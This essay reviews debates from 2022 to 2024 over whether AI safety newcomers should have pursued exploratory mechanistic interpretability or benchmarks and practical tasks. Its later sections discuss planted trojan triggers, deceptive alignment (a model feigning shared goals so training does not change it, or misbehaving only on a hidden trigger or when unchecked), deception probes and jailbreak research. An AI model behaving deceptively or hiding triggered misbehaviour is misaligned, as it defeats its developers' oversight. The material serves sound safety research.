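# What critics said safety-motivated newcomers should have worked on instead of exploratory interpretability

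## How newcomers to AI safety came to choose interpretability, 2022 to 2024

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes with those weights each time it processes an input. Anyone with a copy of a model can read all of these numbers, but nobody can tell from the raw values why a language model wrote one sentence and not another. Much of the work on this problem comes from AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Safety researchers hope to learn from a model's internals whether its good behaviour is genuine.

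Between 2022 and 2024, many newcomers to AI safety (students, career changers and early-stage researchers) entered the field through exploratory interpretability. Critics said much of that effort should have gone to benchmarks for interpretability methods, practical tasks such as finding a model's hidden objective, tests on models deliberately built to misbehave, or safety work that does not involve looking inside models. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted towards practical tasks, while other researchers defended curiosity-driven basic science. Judging this dispute requires knowing what the newcomers were doing and why it was so easy to start.

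### What the field studies

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, sets an ambitious goal of completely specifying a network's computation, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode. Neel Nanda, a researcher who wrote much of the field's teaching material, has compared the job to recovering source code from a compiled program. In practice the label also covers looser work. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, points out that mechanistic interpretability does not require a causal chain from input to output, so it overlaps heavily with causal interpretability but is not identical to it. Students could say they did interpretability whether they took a network apart piece by piece or trained a small classifier on its activations.

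A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. For example, early layers of image models often contain a family of neurons that each respond to a curve at a different angle. Nanda gives this example in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), his list of research problems for beginners.

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one recognisable computation. In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced one in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands somebody a drink, the model continues with "Mary". Some of its attention heads (components that move information between words) detect the name that occurs twice, others suppress it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. If an important name mover is deleted, a later head takes over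 its function, so deleting a component to see what breaks is a less reliable test than it appears. Nanda presents this takeover as a research problem.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. Kenneth Li and later Nanda studied Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe on its activations can recover the board position, which was not in the training data, and when researchers edit the model's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves change accordingly.

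A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, a researcher can run the model on a joyful prompt and a sad one, then subtract the second set of activations from the first. If the method works, adding the difference while the model writes something new makes the text more cheerful.

Sparse autoencoders address a problem that researchers call superposition. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It might turn several hundred unreadable numbers into a dozen active features, one of which responds to little besides DNA sequences. Nanda's list of December 2022 does not discuss the method. By July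 2024 he considered it one of the more interesting areas in the field and, partly for that reason, had stopped recommending his list as a source of problems.

### What the work was meant to achieve

A theory of impact is a step-by-step account of how a piece of research would reduce risk from AI. Nanda collected 19 of them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which he wrote that spring while working at the AI company Anthropic. The post became the standard statement of the field's purpose, although he presented it as early, scattered thinking and later said it took him one to three hours.

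Several entries concern inspection. Developers could check a finished model for misalignment (goals that differ from what its makers intended) and deploy it only if they found none, or they could look specifically for deception, which Nanda thought less demanding than a full audit. Other entries concern training. Developers could reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons, catch a bad goal before the model is capable enough to hide it, or build an interpretability tool into the training objective. The remaining group is scientific. Researchers might learn to predict what larger models will do, or could explain why a model gives misaligned answers and so speed up other researchers' safety work.

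The social entries are more indirect. Clear evidence that a model is deceptive might persuade sceptics or help developers agree on a slowdown. Regulators might demand inspections once they are possible, and rival developers might trust each other more if they could examine each other's systems. "Microscope AI" is the idea of training a system and extracting what it has learned without ever deploying it. Another entry is the question of whether understanding a black box needs a theory of impact at all.

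Nanda had a small discussion group score the 19. The group rated help to other alignment research highest, followed by auditing for deception and then auditing in general, and rated trust between rival developers lowest. He warned readers not to take these off-the-cuff scores seriously. The scores reflected a disagreement about whether to use interpretability tools during training or only afterwards. Nanda favoured auditing a finished model. He argued that a model gets no feedback about how its thoughts are represented internally, so nothing teaches it to disguise them. He doubted that a tool would keep working if it were used during training, because optimisation pressure would tend to break it. Others in the group preferred using tools during training, because a deceptive model might learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its activations, and a tool used earlier could steer training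 away from deceptive models before a skilled one appears.

It is doubtful that these theories did much to guide anyone's choice of project. Looking back, Nanda himself wavered on whether researchers should think about impact day to day or just do good science and take the easy wins. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), by the organiser of a workshop for AI researchers that summer, describes an exercise there inspired by the longlist. Many attendees were already excited about studying model internals, and the exercise was meant to help them work out what they were aiming for.

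### Why it was easy to start

By the time of his interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda had left Anthropic and was doing independent research and producing resources to build up the field. The best known of these were the 200 problems, which he wrote mainly for people new to the field and sorted into nine categories, from circuits in toy language models to reinforcement learning. Each problem has a grade from A to D. An A problem should take a beginner, after some preparation, between a few days and two weeks; a B problem takes several weeks; a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months; and a D problem is an ambitious idea that still needs planning. One problem is to reverse engineer a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers. Another is to work out the weights of a single interpretable neuron in a one-layer language model, which to Nanda's knowledge nobody had yet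 done, so a beginner could hope to be the first.

The equipment was inexpensive because newcomers could get interesting results from models small enough for a student to run, or from models that somebody else had already trained. Nanda's free software library TransformerLens made the basic operations quick, and his website Neuroscope showed which passages of text most activated each neuron in several language models. He also lowered the stakes by counting a failed project as a big win if its author learned something from it.

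Nanda said he chose the problems he thought beginners could most easily make progress on, and left out many impactful directions that were less concrete. The list ranked problems by difficulty and by how exciting he found them, not by their effect on risk. Some of that caution was lost as the recommendation spread. In January 2023 somebody answering the forum question *What's the simplest concrete unsolved problem in AI* pointed to the list because an experienced researcher had finally laid out specific problems with guidance for newcomers, but added that they had not looked at it closely. Jay Bailey put the problems into a *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, where people could pick one and find collaborators. A course page at Calvin University directed students to the list and to a hackathon.

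Apart Research, which runs weekend research events in AI safety, organised the hackathons. *The Interpretability Hackathon*, which Nanda co-hosted in November 2022, drew 25 entries. Its event page at Alignment Jam (2022) offered templates so that participants could spend their 48 hours on research rather than searching for code. Nanda commented on projects afterwards and called one of them, a method for finding out what a neuron responds to, "really awesome", according to *Results from the interpretability hackathon* (2022). The page for the January 2023 event at Alignment Jam (2023) lists Nanda as speaker and his problem list as a source of ideas. Someone with a free weekend could get code, a question and a leading researcher's attention, and few other kinds of safety research offered beginners anything similar.

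Longer programmes also taught interpretability. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, taught machine learning to future safety researchers in London for six weeks in May and June 2023. Kathryn O'Rourke and Callum McDougall (2023) reported that 8 of its 24 days of core teaching covered transformers (the architecture behind language models) and mechanistic interpretability, with much of the content drawn from Nanda's material. Participants rated that part highest. O'Rourke and McDougall thought the emphasis was partly justified, because interpretability gives quick feedback, has many open problems, and doesn't require much prior knowledge or computing power. But they also attributed some of its popularity to the abundance of teaching material from programmes like their own, and they wanted a more balanced course. Some of the people drawn in by good exercises went on to write more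 of them.

### The counts from 2023

The figures that critics quote come mostly from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an August 2023 post that challenged the whole case for interpretability. Fourteen of the 16 final projects at ARENA that June were on interpretability, and Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie also reported, without giving numbers, that the students at three recent ML4Good bootcamps he had seen first-hand were all initially interested in interpretability. He added, also without numbers, that the interpretability streams at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, were among the hardest to get into.

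An organiser who had run that ARENA course objected to this use of its projects. The organiser said the final projects were meant to teach engineering skills and give people practice working as a group, not to turn them into safety researchers or produce impressive results. The original plan didn't even favour safety topics, but participants drifted towards interpretability because they spent their days around people doing interesting work in it. When asked how their views had changed, some reported a better opinion of interpretability and others a worse one, while their opinions of technical safety research as a whole improved more consistently. The organiser had also chosen interpretability instead of a career in finance, not instead of another kind of safety research, but conceded that the course might have leaned too far towards interpretability.

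The count is solid evidence of what attracted beginners on the course, and this reply doesn't change that. Fourteen projects out of 16 is too lopsided to be an accident, and it fits what the course's own staff said about the balance of their teaching. The reply is a good answer to anyone who uses the count to show where participants ended up, because it is much weaker evidence of that. O'Rourke and McDougall found that more participants left ARENA interested in governance work than had arrived with that interest, which surprised them because they had set out to produce technical researchers.

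The hackathon ratio, by contrast, covers several events, but the events differed in more than topic. Apart Research's December 2022 hackathon on testing AI systems drew 34 participants and produced 11 projects, compared with 25 projects at the November interpretability hackathon. The difference is in the same direction as Segerie's figure. However, the December event took place a week before Christmas, and it is unknown how much of the gap was due to the timing or to the appeal of a well-known co-host.

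Both figures also combine very different kinds of work. Among the ARENA projects that O'Rourke and McDougall singled out, one looked inside a maze-solving network to find out how it came to pursue the wrong goal, and another probed a language model for truthfulness. Both projects addressed a safety question, but a count of "interpretability projects" does not separate them from the open-ended exploration that critics mainly had in mind. In the discussion under Segerie's post, a commenter who rejected most of it and thought interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning still conceded that, given these figures, junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight.

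### The value of a field and of one more person in it

That commenter's two opinions are consistent, because a field can be extremely valuable while one more recruit adds little to it. The field's marginal value is the good that the next newcomer would add. In an invented example, a field of 100 people does 500 units of good and the next arrival would add 1, while a neglected field of 5 people does 20 units and the next arrival would add 3. The newcomer should join the neglected field, even though the larger one does far more good in total.

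Diminishing returns of this kind are common because the first people in a field tend to take the best problems, but they aren't inevitable. A newcomer who writes a library that everybody uses can contribute more than the previous ten did. Marginal value also depends on the person. Someone with a talent for reverse-engineering small networks may add more in a crowded field than they would as a mediocre policy analyst in an empty one.

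The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative that the person gives up. A participant who would otherwise have built a safety benchmark gives up that benchmark by choosing an interpretability project. The ARENA organiser who would otherwise have gone into finance gave up almost nothing of value to AI safety. Opportunity cost also grows with the commitment. A weekend hackathon takes a weekend, but it may also influence what the participant does over the next few years, and nobody counted that influence in 2023. To show that newcomers chose badly, a critic has to name other work that they could realistically have done and argue that one more beginner would have added more there.

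## The case for benchmarks with known answers

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, wanted safety researchers above all to test their interpretability tools on problems with known answers. He made this case in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (EIS), a series of 12 posts that he began on 9 February 2023. He started from the puzzle that interpretability plays a part in almost every plan for making AI safe, yet engineers get little use out of it. Casper worked in the field himself and said that much of the research he criticised had shaped his own thinking. But he thought safety researchers should adjust their approach, especially since large efforts were under way to bring junior people into the field.

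### What Casper objected to

Casper's first complaint was about cherry-picked results. Researchers who study image models often use feature visualisation, which generates a picture that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The pictures at the top of a well-known 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues are easy to describe. Casper looked at some random ones from a deep layer of another network and found them much less clear, which in his experience was typical. Circuits have a similar problem, because a large network contains so many possible subnetworks that anyone who examines enough of them can find a few that fit a simple explanation. If researchers publish only their best examples, the field will also come to favour methods with impressive best-case results, even though safety depends on the average or worst case.

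Casper also objected to toy tasks, such as detecting curves. A person can often write a short program for such a task, so it isn't hard to guess what the network might be doing. Engineers use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, and for those tasks the mechanism is hard to guess. When Filan interviewed him on AXRP, Casper divided mechanistic interpretability into forming a hypothesis about the mechanism and testing it. He thought the testing was going reasonably well, but he compared forming the hypothesis to program synthesis, the old and hard problem of getting a computer to write a program from a description of the task.

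Human experts had done that step by hand on toy tasks, but a large model would require more labour than anyone could supply. Casper concluded that automating the step was the only mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritise. One commenter thought this standard was too strict and suggested looking for methods where the human labour needed grows very slowly with the size of the network.

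Casper thought mechanistic interpretability had produced little of practical use, and had not yet given engineers a tool they would choose over the alternatives for a real problem. He thought researchers overlooked this because they judged different tools by different standards, and admired a result more if it came from painstaking study of a network's insides. Judged by the same standard, for example, ordinary images from a dataset did better than feature visualisations when Borowski and colleagues tested in 2020 how well each helped people predict neurons' responses to images.

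Casper thought exploration should continue but not take up most of the effort, and he gave Filan three reasons. Powerful AI might arrive soon, the safety community already leaned heavily towards basic understanding, and practical tests show earlier whether a line of work is making progress. The last reason applies especially to beginners, who have little experience to help them tell promising exploration from work that only produces attractive pictures.

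### From a good guess to a useful result

Casper sorted evaluations into three grades. If a neuron's feature visualisation looks like a dog, a researcher who calls it a "dog neuron" on that basis is relying on intuition and has only a hypothesis. If the researcher then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things, that is an ad hoc test. This is an improvement because the neuron could have failed, but it might still do something more complicated that happens to correlate with dogs.

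To reach the top grade, the researcher has to do something useful with the interpretation. In Casper's example, the researcher deletes the neuron, and the network stops recognising dogs, even in unusual pictures, but handles everything else as before. (Even this test can miss a part that has a stand-in, like the name movers in GPT-2 Small.)

A team that designs its own ad hoc test can also choose one that favors its method. Casper admitted that he had used weak measures himself. To see how common the problem was, he searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, for "interpretability" in the title. He found four and judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. But four papers are a small sample, and one was mainly theoretical. None belonged to the circuit research that newcomers were taking up, so his search is much stronger evidence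 for a complaint about interpretability in general than for one about the newcomers' choice of research.

Casper says a useful test can take three forms. A tool might help someone predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, for instance by revealing what triggers a bad behaviour. It might help them edit the model in an intended way, such as by removing that behaviour. Or it might let them replace the network with a simpler program, which they could hardly do without understanding what the network did.

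At the end of the sequence, Casper recommended several projects, including benchmarks built on tests like these. He also wanted people to look for flaws in real systems, and praised a team at ETH Zurich that had done this for the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. He suggested combining existing tools, searching for new ones where interpretability meets neighbouring fields, and making networks that are easier to interpret. He wanted more work on latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activations during training to provoke bad behaviour, and then train the model not to respond that way. Automatically translating networks into programs was probably the hardest project on his list, and would have been a poor first one for most newcomers. Casper thought it might be the biggest challenge in mechanistic interpretability.

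### Two networks with a secret rule

Casper turned the replacement test into two public challenges. For each, he invented a secret rule for sorting inputs into two classes, trained a small network on the resulting labels, and published the network. Entrants had to work out the rule and explain how the network arrived at its answers. As far as he knew, a solution would be the first mechanistic explanation of a task that the researchers had not picked for themselves. He and Nanda together offered $1,500 in donations to charity. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn attempted both challenges at an Alignment Jam hackathon and finished the write-ups afterwards.

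One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes and matched the secret rule on 96% of new images. The rule compared each image with one particular handwritten 1, putting images very close to it or very far from it in one class and the rest in the other. In a layer of 200 neurons, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn identified 48 that detected similarity to this 1, 31 that detected similarity to its negative, and 121 that did nothing useful. They tested this explanation by replacing each neuron's activation with one from a different image, chosen so that the network's answer should not change if the explanation was right. About 93 to 94% of the answers stayed the same.

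In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted only the hint he had published, the picture of the 1, because it let someone else find the rule just by playing with the model, without looking inside. Finding the rule was therefore weak evidence of understanding on its own, and most of the evidence came from the swapping test.

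The other network was a one-layer transformer that classified pairs of whole numbers. A deliberately awkward formula with square roots, a fractional power and several conditions determined the right class, and the network was correct for 97% of the pairs it had not seen in training. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that it did almost all of its computation in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs. They did not recover the formula, and argued that nobody could feasibly extract it because the network seemed to classify a new pair by its similarity to nearby pairs. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk".

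He concluded from it that if networks mostly fill in the gaps between examples, they may contain no tidy program to find. Even an excellent account of a model's mechanism might then teach people little about the subject the model had learned, which would weaken the case for microscope AI. But one contrived formula and one tiny network are weak evidence for such a general claim, because a formula that arbitrary does little to push a network toward a neater solution.

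However, the result shows a difficulty in designing benchmarks. Casper knew which rule had produced the training labels, but he didn't know what the network computed, and no tool can recover a formula that the network never learned. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this difficulty by compiling a human-written program directly into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the circuit because they specified it. Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones, so InterpBench (2024) instead trains small transformers to follow a known circuit. With either, researchers can check whether a proposed circuit is right, although only on small problems.

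Casper welcomed the interest in Tracr but thought that future challenges should move beyond toy problems. A commenter disagreed, because toy problems are open to more people, take less investment, and let researchers work on one difficulty at a time. Researchers can also show that a method works on a small model when it is still too immature for a large one. This is a good argument for keeping some toy problems, especially for beginners with little computing power.

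### Planting a trigger and looking for it

Casper's larger benchmark tests prediction. It uses trojans, behaviours that somebody plants in a model and that appear only when a particular trigger is present. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a trigger and a wrong answer to go with it, for example a fork and the label "cicada".
2. They alter a small fraction of the training images so that the trigger goes with the wrong label, and train the network a little further.
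3. They check on new images that the trigger works and that the network otherwise performs about as well as before.
4. They apply an interpretability tool to the network. Without any information about the trigger, the tool has to produce pictures that show what makes the network answer "cicada".
5. They show the pictures to people who don't know the trigger either, and ask them to pick it from a list.

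The tool's score is the share of people who pick correctly. Ordinary test images cannot replace the tool, because a dataset can expose a trojan only if it contains the trigger.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted 12 trojans in a standard classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were styles. When the researchers repainted a piggy bank in the texture of jellybeans, the network called it a ruler. The other four were everyday objects that happened to be in the photograph, such as a fork, which the network learned to associate with cicadas. Patches and styles worked on 82 to 100% of new images, but objects on only 31 to 43%. The objects may nevertheless be the most realistic triggers, because a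 classifier trained on ordinary photographs will learn to associate forks with food in much the same way.

Some of the tools in the study were saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. Casper and colleagues gave 16 of these a large advantage by supplying images that already contained the patch. They measured how well the highlighted area matched the patch, and most of the tools struggled to beat a trivial program that finds edges. Casper told Filan that an engineer would have little use for such tools here even if they worked, because anyone who has images containing the patch can just look at them.

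Feature synthesis tools generate their own pictures, so they don't need images that contain the trigger. The team tested seven existing tools and two new ones it had built, using ten pictures per trojan. A separate group of 100 people judged each tool, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine. People chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool let people find the trigger more than half the time, and Casper later gave the best rate as 49%. People who saw all the pictures together did best, though not by a statistically significant margin, and nothing worked on the style trojans.

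Pictures of individual neurons inside the network were less helpful than pictures of the output neuron for the wrong label. The researchers took this as a sign that it is hard to learn about a model's overall behaviour by studying certain internal neurons, which would be a problem for a common kind of beginner's project. But the study ranked tools for finding unknown triggers and included no circuit analysis, so it cannot show whether newcomers were wasting their time on circuits.

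Some features of the survey probably made the tools look worse than they are. The participants were online workers, and nobody explained to them how the tools worked. One tool's image of the fork looked like a pile of spaghetti in front of a striped background, and people answered "bowl". Casper thought he would have recognised the stripes as the fork's tines. But when he informally quizzed people he knew, they usually got about two out of four right.

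In other respects the test was easier than debugging a real system. The judges chose from a list of eight possible answers, which nobody has in practice, and a planted trigger tends to have an unusually strong effect on a model. The test is also expensive, because every new tool needs a new group of human judges. Casper and colleagues tried replacing the judges with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but it performed worse.

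### The competition on image networks

From September 2023 to March 2024 the researchers ran a public competition on the network with the trojans. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists a prize of $4,000 for the best new method that beat the 49% record. The network contained four more trojans with secret triggers, and the researchers offered $1,000 for each, to be shared among everyone who identified it by any means.

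Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that Jieun Yun's team had set a new record. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson each named all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two other entries named three, and the fifth, which used one of the new tools from the 2023 study, named only the spoon. Four of the five entries found the chair, although that trojan worked on only 17.6% of images.

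Filan had doubted that synthesis tools should be expected to find trojans. A network learns the label "dog" mainly from dogs, so a tool that looks for whatever most strongly suggests "dog" should draw a dog and not the trigger. One pair of entrants, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, ran into this problem when they generated images that maximised the network's output for a label. Ordinary features of the class tended to hide the trojan, and changing the method only partly helped.

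Both entries that found all four triggers used a clean network for comparison. Nicolson's method works with words instead of pictures. It measures how sensitive the network's answer is to each of a long list of concepts, and picks out those that matter to the network with the trojans but not to the clean one. Yun's team trained an image generator to produce patches that fool the network, and used differences between the two networks to make the results easier to recognise. A developer worried about deception may have no clean copy, particularly if the deception came from ordinary training. An earlier version of the model might serve, but it would also differ in many harmless ways.

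Casper had argued that benchmarks speed up a field by giving it a shared target, as ImageNet did for image recognition. A handful of entries produced a new record within six months, which is modest evidence for his claim. After the competition, Casper and colleagues could say that at least one method had helped people find each patch trigger and each everyday-object trigger, though people still could not find the style triggers.

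### From planted triggers to deception

Casper used a broad definition of deception to connect a network that mistakes forks for cicadas with one that deceives its makers. *EIS VIII*, the eighth post in his sequence, begins with the usual idea of deceptive alignment, from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. A model with a goal of its own has a reason to act as if it shared its makers' goal, because otherwise training might change it. Casper argued that the motive is less important to somebody debugging the model, whose problem is that it misbehaves only on inputs that are hard to find during development. A trojan poses the same problem. He told Filan that the differences between trojans and deceptive alignment were mostly practical, not technical.

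He illustrated the point with an example from Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, in which a model behaves well until it sees the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. Testers can't produce the input that would expose the model, but somebody who can read its internals might still find the part that checks for those factors.

A reader of the sequence replied that it was a big stretch to treat deception as basically a trojan. A trojan ties a definite cue to a sharp change in behaviour. Deception is fuzzier, because whether something counts as deceptive depends on the reasoning behind it, and deceptive behaviour may look much like honest behaviour. Casper asked for an example of deception quite unlike a trojan. One candidate is a model that slants its advice slightly whenever it judges that nobody can check. Casper could call "nobody can check" the trigger, but a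 tool couldn't draw it for a survey participant to pick from a list.

Casper conceded that trojans planted by crude changes to the training data may be easy to detect with tricks that would not work on other hidden flaws. The competition report describes trojans as only a "basic sanity check" for interpretability tools. More seriously, he told Filan that synthesis tools, which his benchmark rewards, would probably miss the most insidious failures, the ones he cared about most, because they find only what their search happens to come across. He thought mechanistic interpretability and latent adversarial training had an advantage there.

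A tool that finds a planted smiley trigger has passed an easy test of a related skill, which is slight evidence that it could expose a deceptive model. Failure is more informative, but only about tools meant to find unknown triggers. Even for those, Casper and colleagues were unsure how much a failure should count against the tool.

These weaknesses come from the choice of image trojans, so they do not undermine the broader case for benchmarks with known answers. Researchers can instead hide something closer to deception in a model, and they have since trained language models to misbehave for such tests. Since 2024 they have also built benchmarks for methods that work on language models, which are much closer to the systems that safety researchers worry about.

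## The case for practical tasks and simple baselines

Casper's benchmarks depend on somebody planting an answer first. Other critics wanted to judge interpretability by whether it helps people do a useful job better than simpler methods do. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, made this case to Nanda in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue that Oliver Habryka moderated. Nanda had just taken on a group of newcomers through MATS, and Shlegeris told him that the argument had immediate implications for their projects. Shlegeris wanted them either to do something useful straight away or to test whether the field's most ambitious hopes were realistic. He saw less value in scaling up mediocre results to bigger models.

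Greenblatt was sceptical only of reverse engineering, in which researchers identify small parts of a network and work upwards to an account of the whole. He was more hopeful about other methods that use a model's internals, and still thought mechanistic interpretability was a reasonable bet for some of the available resources.

### How much of a model the explanations recovered

Nanda's evidence that models have understandable structure included induction heads. These attention heads look back to the last time the current word appeared and predict whatever followed it, so a second "Harry" leads to "Potter". Shlegeris replied that this was a poor description of any real head. He guessed that replacing such a head with a few lines of code that did exactly this would recover 10 to 20% of what the head contributes, and Greenblatt said Redwood's own experiments suggested about the same. Nanda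 had never claimed that the heads did nothing else. His best example was a head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word. Three of his MATS scholars could explain 77% of its effect, but only 30 to 40% with a more specific explanation.

To get percentages like these for a whole model, researchers measure its loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They measure it for the full model, for a version that keeps only what the explanation covers, and for a trivial model that knows almost nothing. The share recovered is then

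$$\text{share} = \frac{L_\text{trivial} - L_\text{explained}}{L_\text{trivial} - L_\text{full}}$$

The four sizes of GPT-2 show why a high share can mislead. nanoGPT's *Reproducing GPT2*, a guide to training small language models, lists their losses on the same collection of web text. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 pieces of text at each step, so a model that guesses at random has a loss of 10.82, the natural logarithm of that number. The last column treats each smaller model as an explanation of the largest.

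| Model | Parameters | Loss | Share of GPT-2 XL's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 3.12 | 93.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 350 million | 2.84 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.67 | 98.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 2.54 | 100% |

Suppose somebody explains part of GPT-2 XL, runs that part alone, and measures a loss of 3.12. The explanation then accounts for (10.82 − 3.12) / (10.82 − 2.54), or 93%, of GPT-2 XL's improvement over a trivial model. But GPT-2 Small predicts text equally well with less than a twelfth of the parameters, so the explanation might leave out everything that makes the larger model better. The share also depends on the choice of trivial model. If the trivial model predicted words by their frequency and had a loss of, say, 7.5, the share would be 88%.

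Greenblatt applied this reasoning to GPT-4. By his rough estimate, which he said he should double-check, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform only at the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovered 90% might therefore cover only abilities that were never a safety concern. He thought the right threshold for large models was about 99%.

Later measurements support the general point. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The reconstruction scored 98.2% against a baseline of setting the activations to zero, but the modified model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They explained that setting the activations to zero does so much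 damage that even a very poor explanation of the model scores well.

Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) reported a similar test on GPT-2 XL. The autoencoder recovered about 97.5%, but the loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06. In the table, a rise of that size would put the model between GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, although the comparison is rough because the DeepMind team started from a different loss. In both tests the autoencoder only had to reproduce the activations, and nobody had to understand its features, so an explanation in words would probably recover less.

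In the dialogue, Nanda called Greenblatt's argument compelling, but he was unconvinced that anyone needed to explain 99%. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from a few crucial places where only the stronger model gets the answer right. He also suspected that the test itself caused some of the lost performance, because replacing one part of a model puts the other parts in an unfamiliar situation. Shlegeris saw no reason to attribute the loss to the test when the explanation might be wrong.

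Commenters disagreed about whether better methods would close the gap. Rohin Shah said that recovering 99% requires including a large fraction of the model in the circuit, so the circuit is no longer simple. He guessed that this was because models really are messy, while John Wentworth thought the methods were just primitive. Arthur Conmy, who had helped study the head in GPT-2 Small, argued that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge an explanation on a narrow task. Greenblatt agreed in principle but expected narrow tasks to be harder, because small errors would hurt performance more.

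The argument is strongest against plans to certify a model as safe by listing all its features, since a dangerous feature could be in the unexplained part. Nanda was also pessimistic about those plans, and thought they would need something like 99.9% of the model explained. Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation would be enough, because parts that people understand individually might still combine into a scheme. He thought it could be much easier to show that a model *is* deceptive, since one convincing example of it trying to take over would be enough.

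### How partial understanding might still be useful

Greenblatt listed six ways in which interpretability might help without explaining 99% of a model, and had a reservation about each:

- Researchers could explain only the components that matter for safety, but explain those almost completely. He thought this would be very hard without understanding the other components as well.
- They could pick tasks where a strong model is far ahead of a weak one. If GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, an explanation that solved 40% would have to capture something the weaker model lacks. But so much of the model is involved in programming that he expected this to be extremely difficult.
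- They could rule out bad behaviour without understanding much else, as people already can to some extent by reading the reasoning that a model writes out. He saw no particular reason to expect this to work inside the model, where a lot could happen in the unexplained part.
- Less ambitious applications might need much less precision. In that case, though, it wasn't clear why anyone should start from the smallest parts of the network.
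- They could try interpretability on various practical tasks and see whether it helped. He was in favour of this, but worried about what would happen if nobody did it soon or measured progress along the way.
- Higher percentages might come naturally with bigger models. He expected bigger models to be harder.

Habryka suggested using interpretability as an alarm. If an innocent question activates a model's neurons associated with murder and deception, that is a warning sign, even if the method misses most deception. Shlegeris thought simpler approaches, such as asking the model questions, were more promising. Greenblatt would have trained a probe to detect deception. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try, although he would have trusted a matching feature from a sparse autoencoder somewhat more.

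Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, proposed a further use in the comments. Developers who want to know which statements a model believes might train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. The probe might learn to detect what humans believe instead, because the model's beliefs and human beliefs agree on every example that people can label. Researchers could tell the two features apart if they knew roughly how the model computes each one, for example if one depends on features for social reasoning and the other doesn't. Greenblatt found this somewhat reasonable but feared that researchers would find 30,000 features that all looked a bit like truth. He also kept asking why choosing a feature would work better than training a probe.

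### The projects that seemed immediately relevant

In 2023, Nanda agreed with his critics that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for practical purposes, but he hesitated to call it "very far" from useful because the future of a young field is hard to predict. He thought understanding the gist of a mechanism might be enough. He also suggested that a promising hunch and some feedback from reality could justify research without a careful theory of impact.

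Shlegeris wanted research to have either a practical task on which people could measure progress or a clear argument that it would eventually be useful, but he didn't insist on a careful theory. Greenblatt was happy for many researchers not to think about usefulness at all, as long as some did.

Nanda proposed studying the behaviour of real chatbots. He was already trying to get his MATS scholars to investigate why models hallucinate (state invented facts with confidence), why they refuse some requests, and why jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) succeed. He also suggested investigating whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer, why Microsoft's Bing chatbot manipulated users, and, more speculatively, whether models plan or have goals. Shlegeris said these questions were far harder than anything interpretability had been applied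 to, and that he would be shocked and very impressed if work on any of them succeeded by his standards.

Their most detailed proposal was a project on refusal. Nanda suggested starting with a chatbot such as Llama 2 7B Chat and changing a key word in a request, for instance from "bomb" to "carrot". Researchers could then swap activations between the two versions to find the components that matter most, and train a sparse autoencoder on those components' outputs to look for understandable features. He expected the plan to change several times.

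Greenblatt proposed judging success by whether researchers could write requests that look completely innocent but that the model refuses. Their understanding of the mechanism would then have let them predict something surprising about the model's behaviour. A week later, Andy Arditi cited the dialogue in a post about early experiments on refusal in the same Llama model.

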